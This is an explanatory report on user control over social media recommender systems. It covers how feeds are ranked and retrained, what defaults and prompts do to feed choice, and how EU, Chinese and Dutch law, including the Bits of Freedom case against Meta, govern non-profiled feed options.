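# User control over recommender systems through defaults and personalisation settings

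## How a recommender system ranks a feed and learns from its users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a user. Social networks, video services and online shops use one because each holds far more material than any person could look through. The ranking model, which is the learned part of the system, predicts how a user will respond to each item. Engineers train it mainly on engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. Users can also send explicit signals by deliberately telling the system what they do or don't want to see, for example by choosing a topic, answering a survey or pressing "Not interested".

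A personalised feed is one that a platform selects and orders using a profile inferred from the user's behaviour. Many platforms now also offer a feed that does not use such a profile, in some places because the law requires it. How much control this option gives users depends partly on what the system does when they choose it.

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of how a feed recommender works. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, its 2023 code release was the first time a major social media platform published its engagement formula. X has since released newer versions. However, in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version and found 13 points where it depends on models, labels or settings that X had left out.

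### One post's way through the system

When a user opens the app, the system has a fraction of a second to assemble a feed, which is too little time to score every post on the platform. It first narrows the posts down roughly, a step called candidate selection. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a reduction from potentially millions of items to about 500. X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700.

The photo gets into this pool easily because the user follows the friend, but a stranger's post needs another route. In the notes to its May 2026 code, X (2026) describes a model with two parts. One turns the user's characteristics and engagement history into a string of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Past behaviour therefore affects which posts are selected before ranking begins, and a setting that changed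 only their order would leave that selection unchanged.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a muted account or containing a muted word.

For each remaining post, X's model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, as well as blocking the author and pressing "Not interested". (By August 2026 the number had grown to about sixty, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code.) In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan summarises the logic of these estimates as one question: how did similar users respond to similar posts? Predictions about one person therefore rest largely on records of other people. Similarity is based mainly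 on behaviour, so two users are alike if they engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are alike if many of the same users engaged with them.

The system now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The common solution is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \times P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight the platform gives to that action. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment has a weight of 10, and the system is ranking the friend's photo against a heated argument between two strangers.

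| Post (invented example) | P(like) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
| Argument | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65 |

The argument ranks above the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo, because the platform gives comments a weight of 10. If it cut that weight to 3, the two posts would tie at 0.23, and below 3 the photo would rank first, even with the same predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) also treats estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

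Platforms change how much weight they give each kind of engagement. In X's 2023 code, a reply counted for 13.5 and a like for 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counted for 5 and a like for 0.5, a ratio of 10 to 1. Those figures may be out of date, since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes on 20 October 2026. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, but cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

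JOPR points out that the weights multiply predictions about one particular viewer, not reactions that a post has already received, so a comment that somebody else left yesterday does not count as ten likes. A large weight may partly make up for rarity. People comment far less often than they like posts, and without a large multiplier the tiny probability of a comment would hardly change the score.

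Many systems are built around a weighted sum, but the details vary. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so posts the user seems likely to report rank lower. It also marks down repeated posts by the same author, and its August code multiplies the scores of posts by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account. YouTube has optimised for expected watch time. Cooper and Chapman note in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* that some systems replace the fixed weights with a neural network that produces the ranking score.

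After scoring, the system sorts the posts, drops any that fail a final safety check, and displays the rest. X's August code selects 50 posts and shows 35. The system then logs what the user does and doesn't do. For example, a video that YouTube recommends and the user ignores has a watch time of zero. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of more than half a million videos.

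The log is an imperfect measure of interest, partly because the system influences what it records. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed. If the user comments on the argument in first place and ignores the photo in sixth, their positions may explain some of the difference, and engineers have to try to separate the effect of position from the user's interest. The log also contains no responses to posts that candidate selection left out.

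The last step is retraining. Training fits the model to recorded behaviour, and serving uses the model to produce a feed. Each logged response can become a training example that pairs what the system knew about the user and the post with what the user then did. Explicit signals play a fairly small part. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on watches, with a completed video as a positive example. The site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but they used watches because they had orders of magnitude more data on them.

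A single comment can therefore affect later feeds in two ways. It enters the user's history, which X's system fetches at the start of each request, so it can change that user's feed without any retraining. If it also enters the training data, it changes the model slightly for everyone. Either way, it can contribute to a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect behaviour and that behaviour affects later recommendations.

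### Four things a setting could switch off

The personalisation pipeline contains at least four processes that a platform could stop separately, although people often speak of personalisation as one process with one switch.

| Process | What happens to the comment | What can continue if only this process stops |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting behaviour | The platform records it | Personalised feeds that draw on older records |
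| Building a profile | The system infers that the user responds to arguments of this kind | Recording, and training the shared model on the records |
| Training on the data | Engineers use it as an example when they next fit the model | A personalised feed from a model fitted to other people's behaviour |
| Serving from the profile | The next feed contains more arguments | The other three |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who presses a button marked "turn off personalisation". Such a button may affect only serving, in which case the platform goes on recording clicks, updating the profile and training on both. The user cannot see this from the feed, which changes at once and makes the setting look effective. If the user later switches personalisation back on, the profile may be as current as if they had never switched it off. The button might therefore help a user who wants fewer arguments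 in the feed, but perhaps not one who wants less tracking.

Platforms have ordinary reasons not to stop all four processes at once. To avoid showing a post twice, for example, a system must keep some record of what the user has seen, even if it predicts nothing from that record. The processes can also overlap. According to JOPR, X's August code represents each viewer by combining recent activity with a longer-lasting set of numbers learned in training. In a design like that, part of the profile comes from training, so users would need to check what a promise to stop "profiling" but not "training" covers.

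### Profiles, followed accounts and defaults

Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling, in short, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests or behaviour. The prediction step above fits this definition closely, because the system uses a person's data to forecast that person's behaviour, such as a 0.06 probability that they will comment. A non-profiled feed is one that a platform selects and orders without an inferred profile, for example by time or by popularity in the user's region. Other people's engagement may still affect such a feed, since "popular" usually means that many people clicked or watched.

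The most familiar kind is the following-only feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, usually newest first. Two people who open one at the same moment see different posts only because they follow different accounts, though the result can look like personalisation. If one follows a dozen bakers and the other a football club, the first sees bread and the second sees match reports without the system predicting anything about either of them. If they swapped lists, they would swap feeds, whatever each had clicked on before. In a personalised feed, two people with identical lists could still see different posts because their histories differ.

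A feed can follow a user's tastes quite closely without inferring them. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for the social network Bluesky that lets users pick sources, write filters and set their own weights. For example, a user can move posts that mention a favourite subject up the feed by giving them a weight of +2. A fixed rule combines these weights with the age of each post and does not use how long the user lingers on posts.

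Users can tell little from a tab's name about how its feed is ranked. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a news report from November 2025 that X had begun to rank its Following feed algorithmically. A feed limited to followed accounts can still rank their posts by predicted engagement, which makes it a profiled feed drawn from a smaller pool. The order matters because few people reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

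A service that offers both a personalised and a non-profiled feed has to decide which one is the default, meaning the one users get if they do nothing. It can offer the same two feeds under opt-in, opt-out or active choice. Under opt-in, users get the non-profiled feed unless they turn personalisation on. Under opt-out, they get the personalised feed unless they turn personalisation off. Under active choice, the service prompts users to choose, and their answer determines which feed they get.

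A service can also offer several levels of personalisation, rather than only all or nothing. Each level, or personalisation tier, is defined by which data about the user may affect the feed. For instance, the lowest tier might use only language and region, the next might add followed accounts and chosen topics, and the highest might add the full record of clicks and watch time. A tier does not by itself limit what data the platform collects or trains on.

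Even a system that does all of this accurately may show people something they would not ask for. The user in the example might comment on the argument, as the model predicted, and afterwards wish the app had shown the photo first. Goyal and colleagues point out that behavioural signals are useful for prediction but need not match what a person deliberately wants. A considered preference is what a user wants from a feed on reflection. Cooper and Chapman similarly urge platforms to design for users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences".

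A user's choice of setting can also be a poor guide to what they want. They may keep a personalised feed because they weighed the alternatives, because it was already on, or out of habit, and the platform's records would look much the same in each case. Evaluating any control over a feed therefore means finding out both what the setting changes in the system and whether the user's choice of setting reflects a considered preference.

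## How defaults and prompts change which feed people use

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited X users in the United States through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment began, 76% of these users said they had been using the personalised algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% said they had been using the chronological feed.

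The 76% might mean that most people prefer personalisation, or only that most people leave settings alone. Telling these apart requires seeing what similar users do when the other feed is the default, and no platform appears to have published such a comparison. Studies of other decisions suggest how much a default could matter, and a method from economics shows what a platform could learn from running the comparison.

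### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons people stay with an option that someone else selected for them.

The most obvious reason people stay with a default feed is that switching takes effort. They have to know that another feed exists, find the setting and work out what it does. Staying takes no work, and many people only check whether the current option is good enough, without comparing it with the others.

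People may also take a default as a recommendation. If a platform opens on the personalised feed, a new user may assume its designers think this feed suits most people. The effect is weaker for people who distrust whoever set the default, so a user who thinks the company mainly wants them to spend more time on the platform may give the default less weight.

The third reason is that people judge gains and losses relative to the default, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Someone who starts with a personalised feed may see switching to a following-only feed as losing entertaining videos from strangers, while someone who starts with the following-only feed may see switching as losing friends' posts in order. Two people with identical tastes could therefore each keep the feed they started with.

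Making the setting quicker to reach would help users who keep the default because changing it takes effort, but it would do little for those who keep it because they think the platform has already picked the better feed for them.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of the same decision, with 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. If a feed's default had that average effect, and 40% of users turned personalisation on when it was off by default, about 67% would have it on when it was on by default.

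However, there is no strong reason to expect a default on a feed to have the average effect found in these studies. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect. An estimated 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones. They also had larger effects when the design seemed to imply a recommendation or to present the default as the status quo. Together, these factors left most of the variation unexplained.

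Ease of switching made no measurable difference, which is surprising because people often attribute the effect of defaults to laziness. But the studies hardly varied how easy it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, this can vary a great deal. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

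The average may also be too high if researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias with a method that estimates which results are missing from a lopsided set. It added eight estimated studies, which raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of a famous effect. They also warn that a second test they used is unreliable when results vary this much.

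In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) later corrected a different, large set of studies and got a much less favourable result. The studies tested nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or the financial incentives. For nudges that alter the structure of a decision, a group that includes defaults, the correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range was 0.00 to 0.43, so this estimate did not settle whether the average effect was zero. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23. Neither figure is a corrected estimate for defaults alone, because the group includes other interventions.

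Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on a research credibility blog, disputes how people have interpreted such corrections. About 91% of the published effects in that collection are positive. The correction models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an estimated average near zero implies that nudges backfired in many unpublished studies. The same data would also be consistent with most nudges having little effect, a few having a large effect, and hardly any backfiring. According to the post, even the correction by Maier and colleagues gives an average of 0.26 for true effects in the expected direction.

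Larger trials give reason for caution about the published numbers. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reviews this debate and cites a comparison of nudges of all kinds. They changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two US government "nudge units", for which the researchers had every result, published or not. Dung notes that some kinds of nudge may still be strong, and defaults are a good candidate. It seems safe to expect that more people will use a feed if it is the default, but the 27 points are a rough and perhaps generous guide to the size of the effect.

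### Opt-in, opt-out and active choice

The three formats differ in what the platform can learn from the feed that a user ends up with.

| Format | What a user who does nothing gets | Why a user might be on the personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The personalised feed | They want it, or they have never changed the setting |
| Opt-in | The non-profiled feed | They went out of their way to turn it on |
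| Active choice | The prompt, until they answer it | They picked it, perhaps because of how the prompt presented it |

Opt-in has the same ambiguity as opt-out, but for the non-profiled feed, since a user may be on it only because they never looked for personalisation.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation study that compared three choice formats. 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default (opt-out), 42% when not donating was the default (opt-in), and 79% when there was no default (active choice). The similar opt-out and active-choice results suggest that most participants were willing to donate and that the opt-in result understated that willingness.

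Asking people to choose a feed might produce results near those of an opt-in default rather than an opt-out one, if many people on personalised feeds would rather see their friends' posts but have never got round to switching. The organ donation study shows only that asking people can reveal which of two defaults is further from what they would choose.

Active choice interrupts people who opened the app to do something else, and they may press whichever button dismisses the prompt fastest. It also works best with few options. In advertising, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes a choice on Facebook and Instagram between sharing all one's data to see fully personalised ads and seeing less personalised ones. A similar prompt could ask about feeds, but the details of how it is written can affect what people choose.

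### How a prompt can steer the answer

Wording can affect people's choices even when the facts stay the same. *Which Way to Nudge* (Goldin, 2016) cites a medical study in which more patients chose a treatment when they read that 90% of people survive it than when they read that 10% die. Similarly, the same button on a feed could be accurately labelled "See posts picked for you" or "Let us use your activity to select posts".

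Whether a prompt asks people to choose an option or reject one can also affect which option they end up with. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, note that in earlier experiments these two ways of asking did not always lead to the same result. "Which feed do you want?" and "Which feed do you want to turn off?" might therefore divide users differently even though they offer the same choice, perhaps because the second question draws attention to what is wrong with each feed.

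Goldin cites field experiments on customised products in which the strength of the default depended on the order in which customers saw their options. People may therefore choose a different feed if a settings page puts that choice after a dozen other decisions rather than first.

Extra steps probably matter more than defaults or prompts, though the evidence is thin. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations for making an option less convenient, compared with 0.58 for defaults. But the estimate for inconvenience comes from only five results, and its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.19. A prompt with "Accept" on the first screen and three more screens behind "Manage options" technically offers an active choice, but it works much like an opt-out default.

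Repeated prompts can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. Suppose an app asks users of the following-only feed every week whether they would like personalisation, and stops asking once they say yes. If each prompt persuades 5% of the remaining users, the share still on the following-only feed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, after 20 weeks and about 7% after a year. The shift is this large mostly because the app prompts only one group. If it asked personalised users just as often whether they wanted to leave, users would move in both directions.

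*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports on a case in the District Court of Amsterdam about Meta resetting users' feed choices. The court found that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, shopping and other decisions that are not much like choosing a feed. Even research on online privacy has rarely tested the relevant designs. Of the 84 nudges in the meta-analysis in *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, only four were defaults and three concerned order.

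### Telling users why they might switch

A prompt can also give people a reason to change. Gao, Lyu and Meng of Peking University designed a trial of such prompts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which lets users turn off personalised recommendations with one click. They registered a pilot, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function* (2025), in January and a main trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025), in May. The two registrations give the same design, dates and sample size.

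The researchers planned to randomly assign 1,200 Douyin users to three groups of 400. One treatment group would first read that turning the algorithm off can help people avoid overuse, and a week later that it can broaden their sources of information. The other treatment group would read the same messages in the opposite order. The control group would read unrelated text of similar length. The researchers could compare the two messages after the first week, and after the second week they could see whether the order mattered.

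The main outcomes were whether people turned the algorithm off and how long they spent on Douyin. Participants had to upload screenshots of the setting, which are better evidence than self-reports. But participants also knew that someone was checking, so some may have turned the algorithm off when they would have ignored the same message in ordinary use.

Gao and colleagues planned a final survey four weeks after the main study. They expected some participants to turn the algorithm off and then on again, and wanted to ask them why. One possible reason is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. A user may want less Douyin next month but still want the better videos tonight. If researchers recorded the setting only once, they would count this user as a success even if the user later turned the algorithm back on.

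The researchers calculated that the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between groups. That is a fairly large effect for a short message, but the calculation assumed that half the users would switch, which gives a yes-or-no outcome its greatest possible spread. If few people switch in any group, the trial could detect smaller differences.

The two trials show how one could measure the effect of information on this choice, but the registry listed no results for either as of April 2026.

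### How many people opt out

EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling, but neither the platforms nor the regulators seem to have published the share of EU users who switch to it. The main regulator, the European Commission, evidently still lacked this figure in August 2025. According to Fabbri, it invited bids that month for research into how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

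The 24% of X users on the chronological feed is the nearest substitute, but it probably overstates how many people leave a default in general. Gauthier and colleagues studied only members of a paid survey panel who said they used X at least several times a month. X also showed the two feeds as neighbouring tabs, "For you" and "Following", so switching was easier than on a service that puts the option deep in its settings.

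Figures for other optional tools are far lower. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) reviewed internal documents from US lawsuits against Meta and TikTok and found that very few minors used tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders, in many cases under 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an opt-in version of the break reminders. These tools limit how long people use an app rather than what it shows them, and the data cover only minors, so the figures are not opt-out rates for feeds. They do show that a company can offer a control and describe it to regulators as a protection while knowing that almost nobody will turn it on.

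Low uptake does not imply that people like the default. In People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want ... Recommender Systems Turned Off* (2024), 61% of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland supported an end to behavioural profiling by default, and 9% opposed it. Campaigners commissioned the poll, and the proposal described the alternative attractively, as content that users decide they want to see. A more neutral question might have produced a closer result. Still, people can easily support a different default in a survey and never change the setting on their own phones.

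### What a choice reveals about preferences

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. This doesn't work when the choice depends on the default, because the same population then seems to prefer different things under different defaults. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what one can still infer then.

Among surveyed X users, 76% were on the personalised feed when it was the default. Nobody has tested how many would use it if the following-only feed were the default, so this example uses an invented figure of 40%. The share on the personalised feed is then $Y(1) = 0.76$ when it is the default and $Y(0) = 0.40$ when it is not.

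Goldin and Reck's key assumption is that some users may choose a feed because it is the default, but nobody rejects one for that reason. If so, the 40% of users who choose the personalised feed when following-only is the default would use it under either setting. Likewise, the 24% who leave the personalised feed when it is the default would use following-only under either setting. The remaining 36% use whichever feed the platform sets as the default.

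| | Uses personalised when following-only is the default | Uses following-only when following-only is the default |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses personalised when personalised is the default** | 40% (always personalised) | 36% (takes the default) |
| **Uses following-only when personalised is the default** | 0% (by assumption) | 24% (always following-only) |

Researchers can measure how a default affects which feed people use without having anyone face both defaults. They can compare two groups that were given different defaults and otherwise differ only by chance, for instance because the platform assigned the defaults at random.

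The method then assumes that people who would choose the same feed under either default do prefer it. These consistent choosers make up $0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64$ of the population, and the share of them who prefer the personalised feed is

$$\frac{Y(0)}{Y(0) + 1 - Y(1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.64} = 62.5\%$$

The evidence so far does not show which feed the other 36% prefer. If $q$ is the share of them who prefer the personalised feed, the share in the whole population is $0.40 + 0.36q$, which ranges from 40% if none of them prefer it to 76% if all of them do. A majority prefers personalisation only if $q$ is above about 28%, and the data cannot establish whether it is.

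The answer for the whole population would be 62.5% if people who take the default had the same preferences as everyone else, but Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases. People are more likely to override a default if they care a lot about the outcome, and those who like personalised feeds may not care as much as those who dislike them, or may care more. If those who dislike personalised feeds tend to dislike them intensely, most of them will already have overridden the default, and the people who remain on it will be more favourable to personalisation than the consistent choosers are. Goldin and Reck found a similar pattern in data on workplace pensions, where employees more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan.

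There are ways to narrow the range. One is to compare like with like. Suppose, again as an invented example, that half of X's users are experienced and half are new:

| Group | On personalised when it is the default | On personalised when it is not | Consistent choosers | Consistent choosers who prefer personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 60% | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| New users | 92% | 30% | 38% | 79% |
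| All users | 76% | 40% | 64% | 62.5% |

Few of the consistent choosers are new users, because most new users take the default. Weighting new users and other users equally raises the estimate from 62.5% to 67%. The higher estimate is correct only if, within each group, people who take the default want the same things as people who don't.

Another way to learn which feed these people prefer is to make the default easier to change without affecting their preferences. A platform could move the switch between feeds to the top of the screen for a random half of its users. Suppose this raised the share who choose the personalised feed whatever the default from 40% to 44%, and the share who choose the following-only feed whatever the default from 24% to 30%. The easier switch would have turned 10% of users into consistent choosers, four in ten of whom would prefer the personalised feed. This would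 be direct evidence about some of the people who previously took the default, though perhaps not about those who would ignore the switch wherever it was.

A neutral active choice could help in the same way, by making the 36% give an answer. If the consistent choosers answered as before, the result would fall between 40% and 76%. But wording and order probably have the most effect on people without a firm view, so a badly designed prompt would replace one bias with another.

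The 40% to 76% range for the share of users who prefer personalisation also widens if some people reject defaults on principle, perhaps because they distrust the platform. In the most extreme case consistent with the data, 24% of users always go against the default, 60% always accept it, and only 16% choose the personalised feed whatever the default. The share who prefer personalisation could then be anywhere from 16% to 100%. It is unlikely that a quarter of users always go against the default, but a few might.

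A harder problem is that people can make the same mistake under both defaults. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who consistently picks a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Their method would count this as a preference, because changing the default does not change the choice. A person who always opens the personalised feed and always regrets it an hour later would also count among the 40%. The method usefully removes the influence of the default, but the consistent choices it identifies may not reflect considered preferences.

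### What one person's choice leaves unchanged

Even a considered choice of feed changes only what the user sees. If a user moves to a following-only feed, their friends will keep using the same feeds as before, posting for the same audiences and talking about the same viral videos. Some users may prefer a feed only because of what everyone else is doing.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea for whole platforms in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, they measured how much the students valued TikTok and Instagram when others kept using them, and how much if everybody stopped together.

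The students first said how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers report that users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual economic reasoning, these amounts suggest that the platforms were making users better off.

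The students then considered leaving when the researchers were also asking other participants at their university to leave, which would shrink the network. The average payment they asked for fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, they considered a deactivation that would cover all participating students at their university, including themselves. On average, they were willing to pay $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram, rather than asking to be paid.

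| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If others carry on as before | $55 | $47 |
| If some others leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap: people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Of these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave this reason. For comparison, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it.

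Users disagreed considerably, which the averages don't show. On the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, so a large group wanted each one to stay. When asked directly, however, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. College students may fear missing out more than older adults do, and four weeks without an app is not the same as a world in which it never existed.

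The experiment did not test feed settings. A user probably loses less by turning off personalisation than by leaving a platform, because they keep their account, their messages and their friends' posts. They may still miss what their friends are discussing, so they might keep the personalised feed for the same reason that students kept Instagram. Such a user could choose the personalised feed under either default, and Goldin and Reck's method would then count them as preferring it, even if they would rather everyone switched to a following-only feed.

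This also complicates the comparison of defaults. Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not affect what people prefer. That assumption is reasonable when a platform changes the default for a small random sample, because almost everyone around those users keeps the same feed. If the platform changed it for everybody, the 36% in the example would all switch feeds at once, and some of the 40% who had always chosen personalisation might have less reason to choose it.

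## What the law requires of default feeds and alternatives

Most laws let platforms keep the personalised feed as the default and regulate how users can opt out of it. Few change the default itself, which would affect all users at once.

Existing rules affect defaults in four ways. They can require platforms to offer an alternative, keep a user's choice, ask users which feed they want, or turn personalisation off for a group such as children.

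| What the rule does | Main examples | What a user who does nothing gets |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an alternative | Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act; China's 2022 rules | Usually the personalised feed |
| Preserves the user's choice | The Dutch court orders against Meta | The personalised feed, unless they have already left it |
| Forces a prompt | Australia's "My Feed, My Way" | Not yet settled |
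| Turns personalisation off for a group | New York's and California's laws on minors | A non-profiled feed |

### What the EU and China make platforms offer

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and three of its articles concern the choice of feed. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, as the General Data Protection Regulation defines it. Either a chronological feed or a list of popular videos would qualify.

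The word "each" matters because one app can contain several recommender systems. Instagram, for example, ranks its main feed, its short videos (Reels) and the comments under a post.

Article 27(3) requires platforms with several ranking options to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. In its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) takes this to mean somewhere like the top of the feed, so that users do not have to search through settings.

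Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made.

None of these articles explicitly sets the default. A platform can start every new user on the personalised feed and still comply, provided the option to switch is easy to find and the design does not push people back. The articles also do not explicitly require a user's choice to last. EDRi argues that the right to make a non-profiled feed one's own default follows from Articles 25 and 27(3) read together, and a Dutch court has reached a similar conclusion about Facebook and Instagram.

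China has imposed a similar duty since March 2022. Article 17 of its rules on algorithmic recommendation requires providers to offer either an option that does not target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. When a user turns recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately. Douyin's one-click setting, studied in the Peking University trials, is the kind of control this rule requires. As in the EU, providers can leave people who never change the setting on the personalised feed.

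### How Facebook and Instagram undid users' choices

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. As Fabbri recounts, its central complaint was that Facebook and Instagram went back to a profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections of the app. Users who chose the chronological feed had no way to make that choice permanent. Bits of Freedom also argued that the alternative was hard to find and that choosing it brought up a different interface without some essential functions. Facebook labelled its alternative "Feeds", with no further explanation.

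The group used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October.

On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had failed to comply with Articles 27(3) and 38. Users have to take a deliberate step to turn profiling off, so the court did not find it plausible that they meant to turn it back on by moving to another part of the app. The court also considered it contrary to Article 25 to make people choose again every time they opened the app.

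The court gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders. As the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later summarised them, Meta had to:

- keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when the user went to another section, or closed the app or website and reopened it;
- make the choice directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both services, and on Instagram's home page on Android.

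Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which it did not fully comply, up to €5 million in total.

Meta argued that changes this radical would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should apply only until the election, which was less than a month away. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply.

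On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the election that had made the case urgent took place with the old design still in use. Meta introduced the changes for Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original order. About 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March because Meta was still fixing technical faults.

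Before the appeal judges ruled on 10 March, Meta withdrew the parts of its appeal that contested the finding that Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding, but planned to challenge it in full proceedings on the merits. The finding therefore stands for now, but because the appeal judges did not rule on it, it is a weaker precedent than if Meta had argued the point and lost.

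Meta argued that the matter was no longer urgent once the election was over. The judges disagreed, because the claims aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. They also noted that 4% of users was a small share but a significant number of people.

The judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because they concluded that the old cap gave a company with Meta's finances too little incentive to comply. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, so Meta would have reached the old cap after 50 days and would reach the new one after 100. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

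Bits of Freedom also argued that the non-profiled feed in Instagram's iPhone app was not "easily accessible". Users reach it through a small downward arrow beside the words "For You", which the group considered too obscure. The judges rejected the argument because they thought it sufficiently plausible that people would recognise the arrow as the sign for a menu. A platform may therefore be able to hide the name of the alternative until the user taps a symbol.

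The complaint about missing functions remains unresolved. The District Court found that Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to it, and the group did not properly contest that finding on appeal. Meta must now remember a user's choice, but no court has yet decided how much worse the alternative feed can be than the personalised one.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reconsider the facts. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get back the design that Fabbri describes as still in use elsewhere in the EU. If it loses, the judgment could influence how other countries interpret Articles 27 and 38.

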